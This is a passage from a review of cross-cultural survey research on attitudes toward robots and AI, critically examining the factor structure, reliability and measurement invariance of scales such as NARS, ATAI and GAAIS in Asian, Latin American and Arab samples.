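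Researchers soon used the scale to test the popular belief that the Japanese love robots. *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) compared 53 Japanese respondents with 24 Dutch respondents and 19 Chinese respondents living in the Netherlands, most of them university students. The Japanese were significantly more worried about robots' influence on society.

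In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) reported a larger study of 467 people from seven countries. They had the questionnaire translated from Japanese into six languages and back, with several rounds of revision. They recruited about half of the respondents at universities and the rest in online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Higher scores in the table mean more negative attitudes.

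| Country | People | From Aibo communities (%) | Interaction | Social influence | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 63 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| United Kingdom | 58 | 50 | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 60 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 32 | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 38 | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 55 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 21 | 24 | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

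The difference in social influence scores between the Dutch and Japanese in 2005 had almost disappeared. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that Americans were the most positive about robots and Mexicans the most negative. But members of Aibo communities were much more positive than other respondents, and they made up 63 per cent of the American sample and only 24 per cent of the Mexican one. The study's statistical model accounted for community membership, but the averages in the table combine members and non-members in different proportions.

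Countries that were more negative about interacting with robots tended to be less negative about emotion, and the national averages for the two correlate at about −0.86. Mexicans were the most negative about interaction and the least negative about emotion. A habit of agreeing with statements might produce this pattern. In the original scale, the emotion items are favourable statements that researchers score in reverse, so someone who agrees with everything appears negative on the other two parts and positive on this one. Latin Americans tend to agree more than most. The evidence is thin because there were only 21 Mexicans, and the only statistically significant difference on emotion was between Germany and Japan.

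Bartneck and colleagues report only the reliability of the three scores (0.79, 0.66 and 0.60), and not an invariance test, which might have shown whether some items worked differently in Mexico. Careful back-translation can't replace that test, because people with the same attitude can still answer a faithfully translated item differently.

Other studies also raise doubts about using the NARS to rank countries. Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, in *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, found the British more negative than the Japanese about humanlike robots, whereas the 2007 study had found little difference between the two countries. The scale's structure may not carry over either. Pochwatko, Giger and colleagues, in *Polish version of the negative attitude toward robots scale (NARS-PL)*, settled on two factors instead of three in a sample of 213 Poles.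 If that is right, the three scores can't be compared between Poland and Japan.

### From robots to AI

Changing the subject of a questionnaire can alter what it measures, just as translating it can. Krägeloh describes how Persson and colleagues (2021) reworded the NARS to ask about AI. In 11 of the 14 items they only replaced "robot" with "AI", but the other three needed more rewording. For example, "standing in front of a robot" became being close to an AI device.

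They collected answers from 1,818 people in Japan and 137 in Sweden, but the Swedish sample was too small for a separate factor analysis. In the Japanese data they again found three factors, but only the emotion factor kept its original items. The other two now seemed to separate concrete uses of AI from hypothetical scenarios, such as AI developing feelings or becoming a living thing.

Translation may be partly responsible, because Persson and colleagues based their Japanese version on English, with some help from the original Japanese items. The change of subject from robots to AI may also have contributed, since people can picture standing next to a robot more easily than standing next to AI. Another possible cause is the sample, which came largely from a university's informatics faculty, an AI art project and their contacts. Persson and colleagues kept eight items, and reliability in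 Japan fell from 0.79 to 0.64. Most of that fall would be expected from shortening the scale, because eight items with the same average correlation as the original 14 would have a reliability of about 0.68.

Krägeloh objects that a scale made only of robot items may miss concerns specific to AI. Even so, 44 of the 96 candidate statements for Krägeloh's own inventory came from robot questionnaires, including all 14 from the NARS. The other 52 covered themes such as ethics and effects on society. By then the NARS items had been adapted from robots to AI and translated from Japanese to English. Krägeloh sampled only Americans, so the results can't show which of these changes affected the answers.

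## Do acceptance and fear separate in non-Western samples outside the Arab world?

In the first ATAI study, acceptance and fear formed two factors in Germany, much as the developers had intended, but the same model fitted badly in China. Researchers have since translated several AI scales for use in Asia and Latin America. Favourable and unfavourable items usually form separate groups in these versions, though often only after researchers remove items or relax the model.

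### The first ATAI study

Between 82 and 91 per cent of participants in each country were university students, and their average age was between 21 and 25. The developers first explored how the items grouped and found two groups in all three samples. They then ran a confirmatory factor analysis on the same answers.

| | Germany | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 461 | 413 | 84 |
| CFI | 0.976 | 0.870 | 0.933 |
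| TLI | 0.940 | 0.676 | 0.833 |
| RMSEA | 0.075 | 0.202 | 0.127 |
| SRMR | 0.032 | 0.079 | 0.059 |
| Loading: trust | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Loading: benefit | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Loading: fear | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Loading: destroy humankind | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Loading: job losses | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Average acceptance (0–10) | 4.81 | 6.88 | 5.22 |
| Average fear (0–10) | 4.64 | 4.24 | 5.15 |

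The British sample had only 84 people, so its RMSEA, which looks poor, corresponds to a chi-square of about 9 on 4 degrees of freedom. A correct model would fit that badly in about one in twenty samples. The Chinese RMSEA corresponds to a chi-square of about 71, which is far too large to be due to chance.

The developers attributed the poor fit in China to the job-loss item, which loaded weakly on fear. But a weak loading alone doesn't make a model fit badly, because an item that correlates with nothing fits well with a loading of zero. To cause the misfit, the item must also have correlated with others in a way the model didn't allow. If acceptance and fear correlated at −0.5 in China, for example, the model would imply a correlation of about −0.09 between expecting job losses and expecting benefits (the two items' loadings times the factor correlation, or 0.23 × −0.5 × 0.74). The real correlation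 could be positive if people who consider AI powerful expect both many job losses and many benefits, and the model can't reproduce that while treating job losses as part of fear.

Dropping the item improved the fit, especially in China, but the remaining four items leave only one degree of freedom, so the better fit is a weak test of the model.

The loadings passed the test of metric invariance. Making them equal in the three countries raised the chi-square by 7.77 for six degrees of freedom (p = 0.255), so even the job-loss item's loadings of 0.42, 0.23 and 0.29 may differ only by chance. This evidence is fairly weak because the starting model already fitted badly in China and the British sample was small. Scalar invariance failed even without the job-loss item, so the intercepts of the other items must have differed too.

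The Chinese acceptance score, 2.1 points above the German one, can't be taken at face value for this reason. Men were also more accepting than women, and they made up 65 per cent of the Chinese sample but only 25 per cent of the German one. If both samples had been half men and half women, the gap would have been about 1.7 points. The gap was 2.2 points among women and 1.2 among men. All the Chinese participants came through two universities, one specialising in technology and the other in civil engineering and architecture.

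Some of the same researchers later compared 367 Germans with 879 Chinese people, most of them students at a teacher-training university and three quarters of them women. Acceptance was again higher in China, so the first result wasn't just due to sampling male engineers. Fear didn't differ significantly. But both studies used the same translations, so the second study couldn't rule out errors caused by the wording.

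Correlations between acceptance and other measures are more reliable to compare across countries than average scores. Participants in Germany and China rated their willingness to use self-driving cars, the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, and two robots. Acceptance correlated with these ratings at 0.31 to 0.47 in Germany and 0.34 to 0.46 in China. Fear correlated with them at −0.12 to −0.25 in Germany and −0.10 to −0.23 in China. None of these correlations differed significantly between the two countries.

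### Expecting job losses without fearing AI

The fear factor accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in answers to the job-loss item in Germany, 8 per cent in Britain and 5 per cent in China. Because the item was weak in all three countries, a cultural explanation is less convincing than if it had been weak only in China. The developers suggest that Chinese technology students expect to work with AI and may not have seen unemployment, at about 4 per cent, as a serious problem. But they acknowledge that the German and British students didn't seem to see job losses as much of a reason to fear AI either.

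The simplest explanation is that many people answer the item about job losses as a forecast. An economist who welcomes automation might give it a 9 and "I fear artificial intelligence" a 0. Someone who dislikes AI but thinks it is overhyped might do the reverse. The item that AI will destroy humankind is also a forecast, yet it had loadings of 0.64 to 0.70, probably because hardly anyone can expect the end of humankind calmly, whereas people can expect job losses and think the economy will adjust.

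The item also doesn't specify whose jobs will be lost. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, whose studies the ATAI's developers cite, found that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by machines, but would rather lose their own job to a machine than to another person.

Evidence from Turkey also suggests that job worries are only loosely related to people's overall view of AI. *The Roles of Personality Traits, AI Anxiety, and Demographic Factors in Attitudes* (2022) compares the four parts of the AI Anxiety Scale with both halves of the GAAIS in a sample of 350 people. Anxiety about job replacement had the weakest correlations of the four, at −0.12 with the positive half and −0.25 with the reversed negative half. The figures for anxiety about humanlike machines were −0.25 and −0.46. The participants' average age was 24, so the result might be different among people in jobs that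 AI threatens.

The job-loss item can make up most of the fear score even when it is a poor measure of fear. In *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale*, AlShakhsi, Yankouskaya and colleagues gave the ATAI to 576 Chinese users of large language models. The users' average answers were 4.5 out of 10 for job losses, 2.5 for fearing AI and 1.5 for AI destroying humankind, so their forecast about jobs made up more than half of their total fear score. A country where people answer 9 for job losses, 2 for fear and 1 for destruction would have the same average fear score as one where they answer 4 to all three.

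The ATAI's developers let later researchers decide whether to keep the item, depending on the sample. That may be sensible within one country, but if a Chinese team drops the item and a German team keeps it, their fear scores are no longer comparable. Asking it everywhere and reporting it separately would be safer.

### Chinese attitudes to large language models

AlShakhsi and colleagues mainly wanted to test Chinese versions of two scales, the AT-GLLM, which measures attitudes toward large language models in general, and the AT-PLLM, which measures attitudes toward the one the respondent uses most. A two-factor model, with acceptance and fear as separate factors, fitted both fairly well, with a CFI of 0.973 and an RMSEA of 0.090 for the general version and 0.979 and 0.078 for the personal one. Acceptance and fear correlated at −0.54 and −0.51 respectively, so people who accepted language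 models more tended to fear them less, but the correlations were far from perfect.

The researchers seem to have relaxed the model slightly without describing the change. For k items and two correlated factors,

degrees of freedom = k(k + 1)/2 − (2k + 1)

With five items, the model has to reproduce 15 variances and covariances. The software estimates 11 values: a loading and an error variance for each item, plus the correlation between the factors. That leaves 4 degrees of freedom, but the paper reports 3 for both scales. The software therefore probably estimated one extra relationship, such as a correlation between the errors of two items.

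Fear scores were less consistent than acceptance scores. Alpha for fear was 0.54 on the general version and 0.55 on the personal one, compared with 0.74 and 0.73 for acceptance. The results table shows the lowest value for fear, although the abstract attributes it to acceptance. In the original British study of the two scales, fear scores had alphas of 0.78 and 0.74. Chinese alphas for the ATAI's own fear items have ranged from 0.55 to 0.68, while *The darker side of positive AI attitudes* gives 0.77 for the German and English versions.

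The weakest fear item on the new scales was "I fear them", with a loading of 0.47, slightly below job losses at 0.50. Destroying humankind had 0.74. In the first Chinese ATAI sample, "I fear artificial intelligence" was the strongest item, at 0.81. This difference may be partly due to translation. The original Chinese ATAI uses *haipa*, the everyday word for being afraid, while the new scales use *weiju*, a more formal word closer to dread. The new scales also use "benefit" in the item about language models benefiting humankind, as in the English, while the original Chinese version uses "enrich".

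Another possible cause is that few of these users feared language models at all. Their average answers were below 2 on both the fear and destruction items, which leaves little room for answers to vary together. Welzel and his colleagues describe this problem with answers near the ends of a scale. The researchers excluded anyone who never used a language model, so the sample can't show how the items work among Chinese people who avoid the technology.

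AlShakhsi and colleagues tested invariance only between 423 lighter and 153 heavier users. They set a limit of 0.010 for the fall in CFI, but CFI fell by 0.012 when they required equal intercepts on the general version and by 0.019 when they required equal loadings on the personal one. They still reported full invariance, allowing falls of up to 0.020 and noting that the chi-square tests weren't significant. Whether or not invariance holds between these two groups, the result doesn't show whether Chinese and British scores are comparable.

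### The GAAIS in Japan, Malaysia and Turkey

The GAAIS has enough items that researchers can drop several and still have a usable scale. In the largest study, *GAAIS-J*, Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025) analysed answers from 3,689 people in Japan with an average age of 52. They judged that the original two-factor model didn't fit well enough (CFI 0.884, RMSEA 0.082, SRMR 0.102). They removed one item, "Organizations use AI unethically", which had a loading of only 0.17, and let the errors of some pairs of items correlate. The fit was then acceptable by the looser standard (CFI 0.943, RMSEA 0.061, SRMR 0.070).

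Letting two items' errors correlate assumes that the items share something beyond the attitude they are meant to measure. This can be reasonable. People who want to use AI in daily life probably also want to use it at work, even compared with others who are equally positive about AI. But software can list the pairs that would improve the fit most, and researchers who choose from that list may be fitting chance patterns in one sample. Yamaguchi and colleagues name two pairs as examples. Their model has 145 degrees of freedom, while a 19-item model without correlated errors would have 151, which suggests that they let six pairs correlate.

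They suggest that because Japanese people tend to trust institutions more, the item they dropped, about unethical organisations, may measure trust in institutions instead of attitudes to AI. But the same item also did badly in Malaysia, with a loading of 0.33. In Spain, the researchers dropped item 3, which is the same statement if they kept the original numbering. An item that fails in three such different countries may be a poor measure of attitudes to AI, because people can like a technology and still think that companies misuse it.

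The Malay version needed the most changes. In *Validation of the Bahasa Malaysia Version of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Azman, Rasudin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 116 academics on one health-sciences campus and removed six of the 20 items. The weakest item was about preferring an AI system to a human for routine transactions (0.14), followed by the claim that AI would be better than an employee in many routine jobs (0.20). After they also allowed one pair of errors to correlate, the CFI was 0.947 and the RMSEA 0.073. They renamed the negative factor "Risk and Ethical Concerns", although the items they removed included the one about unethical use.

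How many items seem to fail depends partly on the researchers' standards. Azman and colleagues removed every item with a loading below 0.50, including items at 0.40 and 0.46. With only 116 people, a loading of 0.46 can't be reliably distinguished from 0.50. The researchers in the Turkish study kept all 20 items, with loadings as low as 0.40, because they thought dropping any would narrow what the scale covered.

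The Turkish version is the clearest success. The original two-factor model fitted without changes, though the fit figures depended heavily on the method of calculation. The CFI was 0.92 and the RMSEA 0.081 when the method treated the 1-to-5 answers as continuous numbers, but 0.974 and 0.038 when it treated them as ordered categories. The British CFI of 0.987 came from a method that treats answers as ordered categories and the Japanese CFI of 0.884 from one that treats them as continuous, so much of the apparent difference in fit between Britain and Japan could come from the calculation.

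Turkish results labelled "ATAI" need checking, because a separate 13-item scale has the same abbreviation and gives scores for benefit, risk and use. *Artificial intelligence use patterns, attitudes, and psychological distress among medical students* reports that an investigator translated the English version of that scale back into Turkish without knowing that a Turkish text had been published. Even two Turkish studies that used this scale may therefore contain different questions.

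### Scales that are meant to give one score

The ATTARI-12 offers a different test because its developers intended it to give a single score. Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, translated it and gave it to 920 undergraduates at one regional Chinese university. They split the sample in half at random and found in each half that the six favourable items formed one factor and the six unfavourable items formed another. The two-factor model fitted one half well (CFI 0.956, RMSEA 0.047) and the other less well (CFI 0.923, RMSEA 0.059). They dropped no items and did not allow item errors to correlate.

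Li and colleagues also tried to separate what students thought of AI, how they felt about it and what they would do with it, but the correlations between these three factors were close to 1 or even above it, which is impossible for real correlations. The students apparently didn't distinguish between the three. Li and colleagues conclude that students judge AI mainly by whether their impression is positive or negative.

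Wording alone could produce the same result, and Stein and colleagues explained the extra factor in their own data this way. Juranek's *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety* also found that a single factor didn't fit the answers of 332 people in Poland. The Chinese result is therefore not evidence that Chinese people think about AI in a distinctive way.

The AIAS-4 can't show whether acceptance and fear separate, because it has no items about fear. Morales-García, Sairitupa-Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation and Psychometric Properties of an Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence Scale (AIAS-4)*, tested a Spanish version on Peruvian nurses who had already used AI tools at work. They report 243 nurses in the methods section but 200 in the abstract. A one-factor model fitted almost perfectly, but they report one degree of freedom where a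 standard four-item model has two, so they probably estimated an extra parameter. The items correlated at 0.75 to 0.86, so nurses who expected AI to improve their lives nearly always expected it to improve their work and be good for humanity too.

### How often the original structure survives

The table includes Spain as a European comparison. Arrows show the fit before and after changes.

| Scale and country | Sample | Factors | CFI | RMSEA | Changes | Groups tested for invariance |
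|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAI, China | 413, mostly students | 2 | 0.870 | 0.202 | None | Germany, China and UK: equal loadings only |
| AT-GLLM, China | 576 users | 2 | 0.973 | 0.090 | Probably one extra relationship | Lighter and heavier users |
| AT-PLLM, China | The same 576 | 2 | 0.979 | 0.078 | Probably one extra relationship | Lighter and heavier users |
| ATTARI-12, China | 920 students, in two halves | 2 instead of 1 | 0.956, 0.923 | 0.047, 0.059 | None | Gender, academic discipline |
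| GAAIS, Japan | 3,689 online respondents | 2 | 0.884 → 0.943 | 0.082 → 0.061 | One item dropped, probably six error pairs freed | None |
| GAAIS, Malaysia | 116 academics | 2 | 0.947 after changes | 0.073 after changes | Six items dropped, one error pair freed | None |
| GAAIS, Turkey | 350, half of them undergraduates | 2 | 0.92 or 0.974 | 0.081 or 0.038 | None | None |
| AIAS-4, Peru | 243 nurses | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Probably one extra relationship | Gender |
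| GAAIS, Spain | 644 volunteers | 2 | 0.851 → 0.926 | 0.082 → 0.069 | Four items dropped, three error pairs freed | Sex |

Among the seven non-Western samples, only the Turkish one reproduced the intended structure with an acceptable fit and no changes. But a Western version also needed changes. The *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* started with a worse CFI than the Japanese version, even though the researchers treated the answers as ordered categories, and more items were dropped. The researchers found the same structure in both halves of their sample, but they had already used the whole sample to decide what to change.

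The 15-item Chinese version keeps eight of the 12 positive items and seven of the eight negative ones, according to *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*. The Chinese averages therefore cover a different set of questions from the Japanese and Malay ones. Even in Britain, Schepman and Rodway later shortened their own scale.

None of the samples represents a national population. Three consist largely of students, two of professionals in health or health education, and one only of people who use language models. The Japanese sample is the broadest, but a survey company recruited it online, and 59 per cent of the respondents were men. Students and professionals are used to questionnaires, so the scales might work less well among people with little schooling. Only the first ATAI study compared countries directly, and the intercepts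 differed between them.

Favourable and unfavourable items separate in every sample that received both kinds, about as strongly as in Britain. The two halves of the GAAIS, with the negative half reversed, correlated at 0.33 in Turkey, compared with about 0.40 in Britain. In Malaysia the two factors correlated at 0.27. In Spain, a one-factor model fitted very poorly (CFI 0.630).

It is harder to show that the division reflects two attitudes and not two kinds of wording. In Turkey, anxiety about humanlike machines was less closely related to the positive half of the GAAIS (−0.25) than to the reversed negative half (−0.46). This difference suggests two attitudes, but a tendency to choose high numbers could also produce it. People with that habit would score high on anxiety and on both halves before reversal, which would weaken the first correlation and strengthen the second. If the habit shifted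 each by about 0.1, both would be around −0.35 without it, as expected if the halves were opposite ends of one attitude. Neither the GAAIS nor the ATAI has reversed items within each half, which could settle the question.

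## Do AI attitude scales work in Arab samples?

Favourable and unfavourable statements about AI also form two groups in Arabic. It is much less clear whether scores mean the same thing across Arab countries, because researchers have mostly tested these scales on students and other educated young adults, and have usually compared only men with women. The most detailed study is by Barajeeh and colleagues, who translated the AT-GLLM and AT-PLLM, the language-model versions of the ATAI.

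### The Arabic language-model scales

One bilingual author translated the English items into Arabic, and another revised the translation. A bilingual academic who was outside the team and didn't know the scales translated the Arabic back into English, and the senior author compared this version with the original. The researchers tried the questionnaire on 37 people and made small changes to the wording.

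Barajeeh and colleagues recruited 304 Arabic speakers through Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take part in research. They removed 55, including people who failed attention checks, answered more than once or never used a language model. The remaining 249 had an average age of 28, and 90 per cent had a university degree or were studying for one. The researchers asked about nationality but don't report which countries people came from. They selected respondents by Arab ethnicity, so some may live outside the Arab world.

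The sample of 249 people gave the study little chance of detecting a mediocre fit (an RMSEA of 0.08 instead of 0.05). The researchers calculated that 204 people would give them an 80 per cent chance, but they based this on a model with 12 items and 53 degrees of freedom. These scales have five items each, and their models have 3 degrees of freedom, so by the same method 249 people give a chance of less than 20 per cent. The calculation would suit the LLM-D12, a 12-item scale of dependence on language models, which *Measuring Large Language Models Dependency* (Alshakhsi, Yankouskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested on 250 Arab participants. The two papers may well describe largely the same people.

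A model with separate acceptance and fear factors fitted the data almost perfectly, both for the general scale (CFI = 1.000, RMSEA = 0.014) and for the personal one (CFI = 0.999, RMSEA = 0.019). In the table, "general" means language models in general and "own" means the language model the respondent mainly uses. The British loadings come from the original study of the two scales.

| Item | General: Arab loading | General: British loading | Own: Arab loading | Own: British loading |
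|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Benefit humankind | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Fear | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Destroy humankind | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Job losses | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Like the Chinese models, the Arabic ones have 3 degrees of freedom instead of 4, but here the paper explains why. The researchers let the errors of the items "will benefit humankind" and "will cause many job losses" correlate after the software indicated that this would improve the fit. They don't report how well the model fitted without this change. The near-perfect figures therefore describe a slightly relaxed version of the ATAI's structure.

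The change makes sense. On the general scale, the loadings and the correlation between the factors imply that expecting benefits and expecting job losses should correlate at about −0.13, but the published total scores suggest that the real correlation is slightly positive, at roughly 0.1. Barajeeh and colleagues argue that respondents may weigh benefits and job losses together as wider consequences of the technology, and that each item still belongs to its own factor. The second point is reasonable for the benefit item. But the job-loss item was the weakest, as in other countries, and the fear factor accounts for only 21 per cent of its variation on the general scale and 15 per cent on the personal one.

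### Reading too much into the loadings

Barajeeh and colleagues conclude from the table that trust is less central to acceptance among Arabs than among Britons, and they advise practitioners to add other signs of acceptance. But a factor with only two items gives little information about which item is more central. The product of the two loadings has to match the correlation between the items, which is about 0.54 on the general scale and 0.51 on the personal one, but the size of each loading depends on the two items' much weaker correlations with the fear items. On the personal scale, the benefit item has a loading of 0.99, which makes "acceptance" almost identical to the answer to that single question.

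The corresponding British correlations were about 0.64 and 0.60. Arab respondents' answers on trust and benefit were therefore slightly less correlated, but with samples of 249 and 526 people, differences of that size could be due to chance.

The high loading for "destroy humankind" shows that the item distinguishes more fearful people from less fearful ones, not that many people are afraid. The researchers describe it as a "sharper expression of existential fears among Arab respondents" and recommend that communicators make these fears a priority, but the average scores give a very different impression.

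| Average answer (0–10) | AI | Language models in general | Own language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Benefit humankind | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Fear | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Destroy humankind | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Job losses | 7.2 | 6.8 | 6.5 |

Most respondents evidently didn't expect language models to destroy humankind. Many expected job losses, although that item is a weak measure of how afraid they were in general.

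The loadings don't show that Arabs and Britons understood the questions in the same way, either, because Barajeeh and colleagues compared results from two separate analyses and didn't fit a single model to both groups.

### Are acceptance and fear really separate here?

Acceptance and fear correlated at −0.37 for language models in general and −0.26 for people's own model. These correlations are weak for supposed opposites, which suggests that many respondents had mixed feelings. But with the Arabic items, as with the originals, agreeing with everything raises both scores. If the tendency to agree varied as much between people as in the earlier example (a variance of 0.3), a true correlation of −0.78 would appear as −0.37. This is plausible because Baron-Epel and colleagues found that Arab citizens of Israel gave more agreeing answers than Jewish citizens.

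Reliability was modest. Cronbach's alpha for acceptance was 0.68 on both scales, and alpha for fear was 0.75 on the general scale and 0.68 on the personal one. All four values were lower than in Britain. Barajeeh and colleagues reasonably point out that the original ATAI studies had similar values and that very short scales rarely do better. They also mention that the British sample was larger, but a larger sample makes an estimate of reliability more precise without raising it.

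The researchers checked the new scales against the ATAI, which participants answered in the same survey. Acceptance of language models in general correlated at 0.78 with acceptance of AI, and the two fear scores correlated at 0.81. The correlations for people's own model were slightly lower, at 0.73 and 0.75. Since the items differ only in what they refer to, high correlations were almost certain.

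Barajeeh and colleagues put more weight on the variation that the ATAI left unexplained. Together with a question about self-confidence, the ATAI accounted for 54 to 66 per cent of the variation in the four scores, and they treat the other 34 to 46 per cent as specific to language models. Most of this unexplained variation is probably measurement error. An alpha of 0.68 implies that about 32 per cent of the variation in a score is error. For each of the four scores, such error would make up roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the unexplained variation. The averages are better evidence that people distinguish between language models and AI, because respondents reported clearly less fear of language models than of AI.

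A stricter test would be whether the scores predict behavior. The survey asked how often respondents used language models, but the researchers used the answers only to exclude people who never did. The self-confidence question correlated weakly with acceptance (0.27 and 0.20) and added nothing once ATAI scores were in the statistical model. The LLM-D12 study offers a little more support, since Arab participants who relied on language models to get things done were also more accepting of AI.

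### Invariance between men and women

Barajeeh and colleagues used the usual limits of 0.010 for the change in CFI and 0.015 for the change in RMSEA. Each row below shows the result of also making the named values equal for the 129 women and 119 men.

| Scale and step | Change in CFI | Change in RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| General: loadings | −0.012 | +0.013 |
| General: intercepts | −0.006 | −0.003 |
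| General: error variances | −0.023 | +0.010 |
| Own: loadings | 0 | 0 |
| Own: intercepts | −0.007 | +0.032 |
| Own: error variances | −0.012 | +0.013 |

Four of the six steps exceed one of the limits. The researchers accept three of these anyway because the chi-square tests weren't significant, and concede only that error variances differ on the general scale. In their abstract, they call this "strong measurement invariance across genders".

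Neither the breaches nor the non-significant tests show whether the scales work differently for men and women. The breaches could be due to chance, since changes of this size are common in models with so few degrees of freedom. The tests could have missed a half-point difference in intercepts, because the groups had only about 125 people each. "No clear sign of a problem" would be more accurate than "strong".

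The study shows that among young, educated Arabic speakers who use language models, answers to the acceptance items correlate with one another, as do answers to the fear items. It does not support comparisons between Egyptians and Moroccans, or between Arabs and Britons.

### Two Arabic versions of the GAAIS

The GAAIS has 20 items, so it is a harder test of whether an attitude scale keeps its structure in Arabic. Two Saudi studies reached the same conclusion from very different results.

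*Factorial Structure and Measurement Invariance of the General Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (AlShamrani, 2025) tested a new translation of the scale on 461 students at Taif University and described the two-factor model's fit as good. The RMSEA of 0.075 was acceptable, but the TLI was only 0.837, well below even the looser standard of 0.90. The published figures imply a CFI of about 0.855. Researchers in Japan and Spain revised their versions after similar results.

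AlShamrani also found full invariance between men and women, which is some reassurance that the translation doesn't favour one sex. It doesn't show that the 20 items form two distinct groups, because a model that fits both sexes equally poorly can still pass an invariance test.

The fit was much better in a study of 218 nursing students at three Saudi universities. Salem, El-Gazar and colleagues (2024), in *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence*, used their own translation and compared two models. The two-factor model had a CFI of 0.96 and an RMSEA of 0.055, without any dropped items or correlated errors, while the one-factor model had a CFI of 0.82 and an RMSEA of 0.110. Every loading was above 0.50, which was not true of several GAAIS items in Malaysia and Japan.

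The two Saudi studies used different translations and different kinds of students, so it isn't clear why one fitted so much better. Giving each translation to a random half of the same class would show whether the wording was responsible.

Salem and colleagues also provide some of the best Arab evidence that hopes and worries about AI are distinct, because the two halves of the scale related differently to personality. Students who were more open to new experiences were more positive about AI (a correlation of 0.50) but not significantly less worried. More conscientious students were more worried (0.32) but not significantly less positive. Agreeableness correlated at 0.49 with the negative half and only −0.15 with the positive half. If the halves were opposite ends of one attitude, each trait should have correlated about equally strongly with both, in opposite directions.

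Comparing these scores with those from other studies requires checking how the negative half was scored. The students averaged 3.37 out of 5 on the positive half and 2.39 on the negative half, where Salem and colleagues treat a high score as a more negative attitude. The scale's developers reverse the negative half, which would turn 2.39 into 3.61. If the unreversed 2.39 were compared with reversed scores, Saudi students would look far more worried than they were.

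### Comparisons among Arab countries

The clearest evidence that an Arabic AI questionnaire can work the same way in several countries comes from a measure of literacy, not attitudes. In *Multinational validation of the Arabic version of the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale*, Hobeika, Hallit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,849 university students in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine in July 2023. The scale kept its original four factors, had an alpha of 0.92, and passed the tests of equal loadings and equal intercepts across sex and country.

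This is encouraging because the four countries differ widely in dialect, income and second languages. Students from Rabat to Riyadh can evidently read a set of items in formal Arabic in much the same way. But people may agree on what it means to know how to use AI and still differ over what counts as trusting or fearing it. The respondents were 21 on average, and three quarters were women.

The same 1,849 people also answered questions about fear, which *From Locus of Control to Fear* (Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) analysed three years later. The four-item scale measured fear of autonomous robots and AI, including fear of robots that make their own decisions, and had an alpha of 0.77. Respondents in Lebanon were more afraid than those in the other three countries, but the researchers didn't test whether the fear items worked equally well in all four. The literacy result doesn't show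 that they did, because each scale needs its own test.

Even the fear score is ambiguous. Kerbage and colleagues describe answers from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid), so the total for four items should lie between 4 and 16. But they report an average of 5.13, a standard deviation of 2.98 and a nearly symmetrical distribution, a combination that is impossible if the minimum is 4. They probably scored the answers from 0 to 3, which would put the average a little below the midpoint of 6 and mean that the young adults were moderately afraid. On the published scale, the same average would suggest almost no fear.

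Trust has now been tested between countries too. In *Trust in artificial intelligence and AI-assisted social and civic decision-making*, Ashour, Alazmi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,023 people aged 18 to 35 in Egypt, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates between January and April 2026. They recruited participants through social media, universities and online youth groups. The questionnaire had 34 items in seven groups, including five items on trust in AI and five on its perceived risks.

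| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure in all three countries | 0.983 | 0.026 |
| Equal loadings | 0.984 | 0.025 |
| Equal loadings and intercepts | 0.982 | 0.026 |

The fit hardly changed, so Ashour and colleagues accept scalar invariance "by practical criteria". A chi-square test found a difference in the intercepts (p = 0.012), but with over a thousand respondents and this many items, the difference could be too small to matter. Average trust did not differ significantly between the three countries. Trust and perceived risk formed separate factors with a correlation of −0.50, the study's closest equivalent to the separation of acceptance and fear.

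The answers themselves are odd, however. The average was almost exactly 3 out of 5 for all seven subjects, from AI's usefulness to its risks. Ashour and colleagues say that responses clustered around moderate levels, but the spread shows otherwise. For five items with the same variance v and an average correlation r,

variance of the total = 5v × (1 + 4r)

The trust score had a variance of 34.1, and its reliability implies an average correlation between items of about 0.60, so the item variance v is about 2.0. An item has this variance when people choose each of its five answers equally often. The other six subjects give the same result to within 1 per cent.

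Survey answers rarely spread so evenly on one subject, let alone seven, and 73 per cent of these respondents used AI often or very often. If nearly every item averages 3 in every country, the intercepts will also be equal almost automatically. Researchers should examine the paper's item-level data before relying on its invariance result. Even if the data are sound, the trust items are new, so the result doesn't apply to the ATAI.

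### Anxiety scales that share a name

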